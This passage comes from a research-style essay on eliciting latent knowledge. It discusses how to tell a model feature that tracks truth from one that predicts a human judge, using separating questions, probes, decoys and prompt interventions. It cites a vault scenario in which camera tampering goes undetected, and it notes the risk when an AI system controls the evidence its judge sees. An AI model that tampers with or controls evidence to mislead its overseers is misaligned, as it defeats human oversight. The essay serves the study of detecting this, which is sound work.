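| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

If the model predicts the resolver well and the search finds both features, more runs should choose the resolver feature as the departure rate rises. At a rate of 0%, the choice should depend on chance and the tie-breaking rule. Far fewer runs should choose the resolver feature on a comparison set with the same number of random errors, because the model can't predict those errors. If most runs still chose the truth feature at a rate of 5%, despite an accurate resolver feature on the list, the theory would be missing something important.

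The search may find no resolver feature. The researcher could then train a probe directly on the departures. If this probe can predict the verdicts on new stories, the model represents them and the search missed the feature. If it can't, the model may not represent the verdicts in a form that a simple probe can detect.

The held-out set needs decoys, such as a buyer whose director shares the chairman's surname but is unrelated. Otherwise, a feature that contradicts the resolver whenever something looks odd would get a perfect score. With 400 separating questions, the standard error of the share answered correctly is at most 2.5 percentage points. Drawing new sets of verdicts is easy, but all draws from one model share its peculiarities, so the experiment should use several separately trained models.

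### Labels from a better judge

Labeling a separating question takes a person or record that is in effect a better judge than the resolver. A feature could predict that better judge instead of tracking the truth. Similarly, when the person who planned a deception labels the scene, a reporter could imitate a more thorough human. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the planner exploits one of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the vault's camera. A reporter fits the planner's labels if it imitates an observer who checks for all hundred vulnerabilities.

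Christiano and colleagues then let AI assistants teach the humans new science, but the same problem arises. A reporter could imitate the best-informed human that the available computing power can produce and still miss tampering that depends on physics that human doesn't understand.

Questions designed to separate the two features can therefore rule out features that predict particular judges weaker than an ideal one, but they can't prove that a feature tracks the truth. How much this limit matters depends on when an ideal judge's answer would differ from the truth.

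In one case, the difference disappears. Let x be the model's information and y the judge's, and suppose that y includes everything in x. The judge reasons correctly and states a probability instead of a verdict. The law of total expectation then gives

E[P(W = 1 given y) given x] = P(W = 1 given x) = f_W

So the model's best prediction of this judge's answer is its own estimate of the truth. Suppose the model gives an 85% chance that Halden's directors knew who controlled the buyer. It also gives an 80% chance that a future archive will prove they knew, and expects the judge to settle on 25% otherwise. The judge's expected answer is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, the same as the model's own estimate.

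Real judges often fall short of these conditions. A judge who must answer Yes or No, and answers No without proof, will reject the claim about the directors if no archive survives, even though the claim is 85% likely to be true. A judge may also lack information that the model has, or rely on a forged register. Later records usually settle questions about elections and most company sales, so a feature that predicts a careful auditor's answer would probably be almost as useful there as a truth feature. The gap is likely to be larger for questions about private knowledge and intentions, and could be largest when an AI system controls the evidence that the judge will see, as in the vault example.

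The intervention test can also help with better judges, because a researcher can vary what they see. Suppose one prompt says that an auditor will review the Halden verdict, and a second version adds that an accidental fire has destroyed the auditor's records. The value of a feature that predicts the auditor's judgment should change between the two prompts, while the value of a truth feature should stay the same. However, a feature that predicts the judgment of a fixed, idealised judge whom the prompt never mentions would also keep the same value, and would be wrong only about facts that such a judge couldn't work out.
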